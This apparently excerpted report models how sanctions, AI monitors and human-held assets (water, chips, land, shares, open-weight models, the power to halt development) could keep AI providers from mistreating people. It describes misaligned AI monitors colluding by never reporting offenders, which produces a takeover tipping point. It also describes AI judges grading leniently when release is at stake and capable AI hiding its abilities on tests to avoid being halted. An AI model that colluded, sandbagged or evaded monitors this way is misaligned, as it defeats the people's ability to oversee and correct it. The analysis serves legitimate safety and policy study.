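In the cases above, the offender is one bad provider among AI systems that mostly behave well. Mohseni asks how much punishment it would take to keep AI systems behaving well. In Mohseni's model, an AI system that cares about people leaves them some of its resources, so it has less for its own growth.

Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned system leaves people a share x_a and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned one leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned systems therefore grow faster than aligned ones whenever σq, the expected sanction, is smaller than x_a. If aligned systems leave people a tenth of their resources and monitors take half of an offender's resources, the monitors must catch at least one offender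 in five to prevent this.

Now suppose the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, and the misaligned ones never report an offender. Let q0 be the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. If a share z of the population is misaligned, the chance falls to q0(1 − z). Each new misaligned system then makes the rest a little safer from punishment. Beyond a tipping point, the expected sanction is too small and misaligned systems take over. The tipping point is:

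z = 1 − x_a / (σq0)

The table uses x_a = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, so misaligned systems spread whenever the expected sanction is below 0.1.

| Detection with only aligned monitors, q0 | Tipping point | Expected sanction if 20% are misaligned | Expected sanction if 50% are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 | None | 0.06 | 0.038 |

With good detection, the population can recover even after half of it has become misaligned. With a q0 of 0.3, it can recover only if less than a third is misaligned. In the last row, the sanction is too small from the beginning, so misalignment can start to spread from a single system.

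Lenient judges would lower the tipping point substantially. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers normally and 23.3% when it expected a good score to lead to release. If those were values of q0, the tipping point would fall from about 40% to about 14%. This only illustrates how much a modest bias could matter when detection is already poor, since flagging a harmful answer isn't the same as catching a misaligned AI system.

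The monitors also need enough power to punish the offenders they catch. If they catch 80% of offenders but can take only a tenth of each one's resources, the expected sanction is 8% of an offender's resources, and misaligned systems spread. None of the experiments with AI judges can show whether real monitors would have this power, because the researchers gave each judge its authority and carried out or simulated its verdicts.

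The household would like its provider to be generous, but generous systems need more protection because an uncaring rival can outgrow them more easily. If aligned systems left people 30% of the resources instead of 10%, the tipping point in the table's first row would drop from 75% to 25%.

AI systems that care about people may also each leave it to the others to act. In another of Mohseni's results, every such system benefits when any of them supports people, so each would prefer that another do it. Those that provide support grow more slowly than those that don't. Punishing offenders on people's behalf probably creates the same temptation, because a chip maker that cares about the family would be glad if a different supplier cut off the provider.

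Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Outside monitors with a detection rate of 0.3 would impose an expected sanction of 0.15 regardless of how many AI systems were misaligned, so there would be no tipping point. Brin's scheme of rewarding AI systems for exposing their rivals could raise q0, but its monitors would still come from inside that population.

In the model, the systems with the most resources multiply fastest. Currently, people decide which AI models to copy and which to retire, and Mohseni counts retirement by a developer as a sanction. Human developers are therefore outside monitors, at least while they can still tell good conduct from bad. If a developer lets AI judges decide instead, the monitors are again part of the population they monitor. Buying the judges from rival companies would only partly separate them from that population, because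 the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made the same error almost eight times as often as unrelated judges would.

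## Assets people could keep as a source of power

Monitors can punish a provider, whether it is a company or a group of AI systems, only by taking away something it wants. People still control many of the things AI needs, including land, electricity, chips and permission to build. If they kept control of enough of these, they could punish a provider themselves instead of hoping that other AI systems would do it.

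### When an asset gives leverage

An asset gives people leverage over a provider if the provider needs it, can't get it elsewhere and can't simply take it. Suppose an AI company cools its data centre with a town's water and would lose $16 million a month without it. The company will pay at most the lowest of three amounts for the water: that loss, the price of another supply, and the cost of seizing the water, including any fines. The table gives these amounts in millions of dollars a month.

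| Situation | Loss without the water | Price of another supply | Cost of seizing it | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts protect the town, and there is no other supply | 16 | None available | 40 | 16 |
| The company could build a desalination plant | 16 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| Courts no longer protect the town | 16 | None available | 1 | 1 |

If the data centre belonged to AI systems with no human owner, the town might be in the last row from the start, unless other AI systems punished theft.

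The town has leverage because it can turn off the water. Some assets bring in money but give their owner nothing to withhold. Suppose the household owned shares in its provider that paid $400 a month in dividends, enough to make up for the cut in the medical allowance. The household could put little pressure on the company by selling the shares, because the company already has the money it raised by issuing them and loses almost nothing when they change hands. If the company's managers moved the profits out of shareholders' reach, the household would have to ask a court to get them back, and without a court able and willing to do that, the shares would be worthless.

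Earning money from an asset can also make it harder to withhold. A landowner who lives on the rent from a data centre would lose that income by refusing to renew the lease, so a threat to refuse is believable only if the landowner has savings or another income.

### Why an essential input can sell for almost nothing

Now suppose that two towns could each supply all the water the company needs. Before AI, each town lived on $5 million a month. Most of the jobs have gone, and without a deal each town has only $2 million. The company still can't do without water, but it can easily turn down either town and buy from the other. If one town asks for $4 million, the other can ask for $3.9 million and win the contract. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets almost nothing for its water and has little more than the $2 million it started with.

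Mohseni proves in general that when any of several identical groups can supply an input, each gets only what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point), however much the AI depends on the input. Small differences between the groups don't help them much. If one town would have $3 million without a deal and the other $2 million, the poorer town could win the contract, but it would still end up with no more than $3 million.

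The towns do much better if they agree to sell their water only together. If they and the company split the $16 million gain equally, the towns get $8 million between them, and each has $6 million a month, more than before AI. But the company could offer one town $5 million to break the agreement and supply all the water alone. That town would gain $1 million a month and the company would save $3 million. The towns therefore need a way to punish a member that leaves, just as the medieval German towns punished Bremen by shutting its merchants out of their trading offices.

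Mohseni's result assumes that any one group can meet the whole need. If the data centre needed both towns' water, neither town could replace the other, and each could hold out for a high price.

A coalition that controls a chokepoint protects its own members, but not necessarily anyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing power and its supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI can keep about 92% of its productivity without human help.

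The other 95% need the AI to care about them much earlier. If the AI can keep half its productivity without people, it has to give human welfare a weight of about 0.81 for this majority to stay as well off as before AI. A weight of 0.73 is enough to keep the population's average welfare at its pre-AI level. At a weight of 0.75, average welfare would therefore be higher than before AI, even though 95% of people would be worse off.

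This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the small group and loses more if bargaining fails. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority wouldn't need the AI to care about it at that level of independence. But both assumptions are plausible for the household, which has little to live on if bargaining fails and which the provider could replace with any of millions of others. The household would need the people who control the chips to use some of their leverage to restore its allowance.

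### Chips and computing power

Computing power is probably the most important input that a few holders control. Goodman (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. This gives the companies leverage over AI developers that rent from them, and perhaps over AI systems that act for themselves. It gives the household no leverage over its AI provider, which might be one of the four.

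Governments have more leverage further up the supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch and American governments already restrict some sales to China, and they could in principle impose similar restrictions on a provider that broke its promises to people.

Cutting off the supply of chips would work slowly, because a provider could keep using the ones it had until they wore out or became too weak to compete. In the meantime, it might find another supplier or build its own factories. Mohseni notes that robots could eventually make AI's whole supply chain independent of people. Until then, a government can also lose its leverage by coming to rely on revenue from chip sales. According to Scott Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the American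 government has said it will take a cut of what the chipmaker Nvidia earns in China. If it does, stopping those sales will cost the government money.

### Land and electricity

Data centres also need large sites and a lot of electricity. Landowners, utilities, towns and state governments control these, so many more people have a say than with chips, but their number makes it harder for them to act together. American states have used tax breaks to attract data centres, much as the two towns undercut each other on water.

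This has begun to change as residents object to data centres' demand for electricity and water. Newsday (2026) reports that some states once eager for data centres, including Ohio and Virginia, have moved to reconsider their tax incentives. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British politician Liam Byrne (2026) writes that by August both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had called for a halt to new data centres.

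Companies could go to Ohio if Texas alone stopped building data centres, or abroad if the whole country stopped. An American halt would still be a serious obstacle because few countries could quickly supply the electricity they need. But opposition to new data centres doesn't affect those already running. A town that sells a site and approves the building can use its leverage only once. It would keep more leverage by leasing the land and making the company renew its permit every few years.

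A provider could also build its own power plants, or persuade a government to take the land by compulsory purchase. The household rents its home from the provider, so it doesn't even own the land it lives on.

### Shares in AI companies and guaranteed computing power

Several proposals would give people a stake in AI as a source of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls this approach "universal basic capital", a right for everyone to part of the income from capital. In July 2026, Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman had raised the idea of each leading AI company giving 5% of its shares to public funds.

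Sanders' bill goes much further and would transfer half of the companies' stock to a sovereign wealth fund. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, and those with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could at first pay everyone in America just over $1,000 a year. The three-person household would get about $260 a month, less than the $400 it lost. A provider that needed nothing from the household could also cut its income by the same $260.

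The voting rights may matter more than the dividends. A seven-person commission would hold the shares and use the votes attached to them to block decisions that hurt the public. If half the stock carried half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholder votes. But managers wouldn't normally ask shareholders to approve a cut in one medical allowance, so the commission would also need influence over who ran the company.

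Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported that 69% of Americans support moving half of these companies' stock into a public fund. Stanford objects that such proposals leave the shares with the government and don't explain how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it. Giving each household its own shares would partly solve this, but poor families might have to sell them, and millions of small shareholders would struggle to coordinate their votes.

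Companies could weaken a public stake by issuing new shares to other investors or moving valuable business abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends international coordination and describes a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country. A company that moved its headquarters would still have to contribute, but only as long as it wanted to sell in that country.

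A stake could make people less willing to use their other leverage. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may see public ownership as insurance against regulation. If every family received a monthly dividend from AI, a government that halted a dangerous project would be cutting its voters' income. Sanders told the Associated Press that companies offering only 5% might hope to "buy off the public".

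Altman has also suggested giving people computing power instead of money or shares. In his original version of "universal basic compute", reported by TechSpot, everyone would get part of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that by May 2026 Altman favoured giving people computing power or a public wealth fund over fixed cash payments alone.

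People could in principle withhold a slice of computing power. But if the slice stays in the provider's own data centre, it is just an entry in the provider's records that the provider could delete. Households would also undercut one another, as the towns did, if the provider wanted to buy back only some of the slices.

Publicly owned hardware would be safer. A 2024 California bill included a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the governor vetoed the bill after OpenAI lobbied against it, as Tech Policy Press recounts. California revived the plan in a 2025 law, which only set up a group to design the cluster. A public cluster would help people most if it could run without the provider's chips, electricity or staff, but that would be much harder to arrange.

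### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model gives people something to fall back on if a provider cuts them off. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, even if it stops releasing new models. Having a copy takes nothing from the provider, so it isn't leverage in itself. In Mohseni's terms, it improves people's disagreement point, so they can refuse offers they would previously have had to accept.

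The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because an existing model doesn't improve. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

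Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Open-weight models may therefore look better on public tests than they are.

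How much the lag matters depends on what people use the model for. A three-month-old model is probably good enough for a family that wants help with a medical appeal. But a town defending its power grid against a provider's AI systems might lose if its own model is a few months behind. The lag could also matter more if AI systems start to improve much faster.

Running the model is a bigger problem for most households. Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and a good home computer might have 32. A smaller model would fit but be less capable. People who rent computing power for the larger one depend on whoever owns the machines, often one of the four companies Goodman lists.

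Groups can do more than a single family can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. A hospital run by the household's neighbours could similarly use an open-weight model, but it would still need drugs, equipment and electricity.

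People who use open-weight models rely on a few companies to pay for training, so new ones could stop appearing. Governments could also ban these models. According to Mozilla, the American government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The power to halt AI development

A government can also withhold permission, even if it owns none of the equipment. It could require a licence to train a new model, or order a company to close a data centre. The American government had no general power of this kind over new models in mid-2026. President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet them, but Newsday describes the vetting as voluntary.

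The power to halt AI development is worth most before AI becomes independent of people. Mohseni models the choice between halting and continuing in two periods. In the first, people have an agreement with AI systems and can keep it by stopping further development. If they let development continue, they have to bargain again with AI systems that are more capable and depend less on people.

Suppose people now get 50 units a year and AI systems get 50. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but the AI systems would then be strong enough to leave people only 30. People do better by halting development and keeping their 50. Both sides lose out, because the AI systems could give people 100 of the 1,000 units and still keep 900.

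A binding promise would prevent that loss. While people can still halt development, they can refuse any promise worth less than 50, and the AI systems would accept any deal that left them more than 50. If the two sides split the 900 above these minimums equally, people would get 500. If people wait until robots maintain the data centres and an order to stop has no effect, they will get 30. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI systems before then.

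An AI that cares more about people doesn't always make them more willing to continue. In another of Mohseni's worked examples, people halted in 65% of possible later situations when the AI didn't care about them and in 86% when it gave their welfare a weight of 0.8, even though both sides could have done better by continuing. The more caring AI had already given them so much that they had more to lose. These halts disappeared only once the weight passed about 0.995. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, but they suggest that people still need a promise about how the AI will treat them later, even if it treats them well now.

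People also have to know when to use their power. If they halt any AI that passes a certain level of capability, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose continued operation is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 30% of AI systems that hide their abilities. Hiding then benefits the AI on average if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 70. Mohseni shows that even an AI that cares about people can have this incentive, because it also wants to keep operating. A poor test result might therefore mean that the AI is weak or that it is hiding its abilities, and hiding them wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

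For this reason, Mohseni advises against basing the decision on capability alone. A government could also check how many people the chip factories and power stations still need, which an AI would find harder to hide. If the number were falling quickly, the government would know that its power to halt might not last.

### When a halt would hurt people or serve its holder

Carrying out a threat to halt AI can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a government closed the data centres that run the household's provider, the daughter would lose her treatment and ten million families would lose their food and income. The provider would know this and might not believe the threat. Refusing permits for new data centres would be more believable because it would slow the provider's growth without interrupting treatment. But it would be a weaker sanction, and a provider that already had enough computing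 power could ignore it.

Whoever holds the power might use it for other purposes. A government could threaten to close an AI company unless it stopped paying allowances to the government's opponents. Some critics of Sanders' fund have a related worry. The Washington Examiner reports in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* that the fund's managers would have sweeping influence beyond the AI industry. The opinion writer Donald Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason to keep AI companies from failing. It might then protect a company that had mistreated people.

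Dividing the power among many holders makes misuse harder, but it can also destroy the chokepoint. If every state could license data centres separately, a company would go to the most permissive one. If all fifty had to agree before anyone could order a halt, the company would need to win over only one. A commission of seven that decided by majority would fall between these cases, since no member could order a halt alone and a company would have to win over four members to block a halt. Under Sanders' bill, though, the president would nominate all seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would probably protect the household only while politicians had a reason to care about it.
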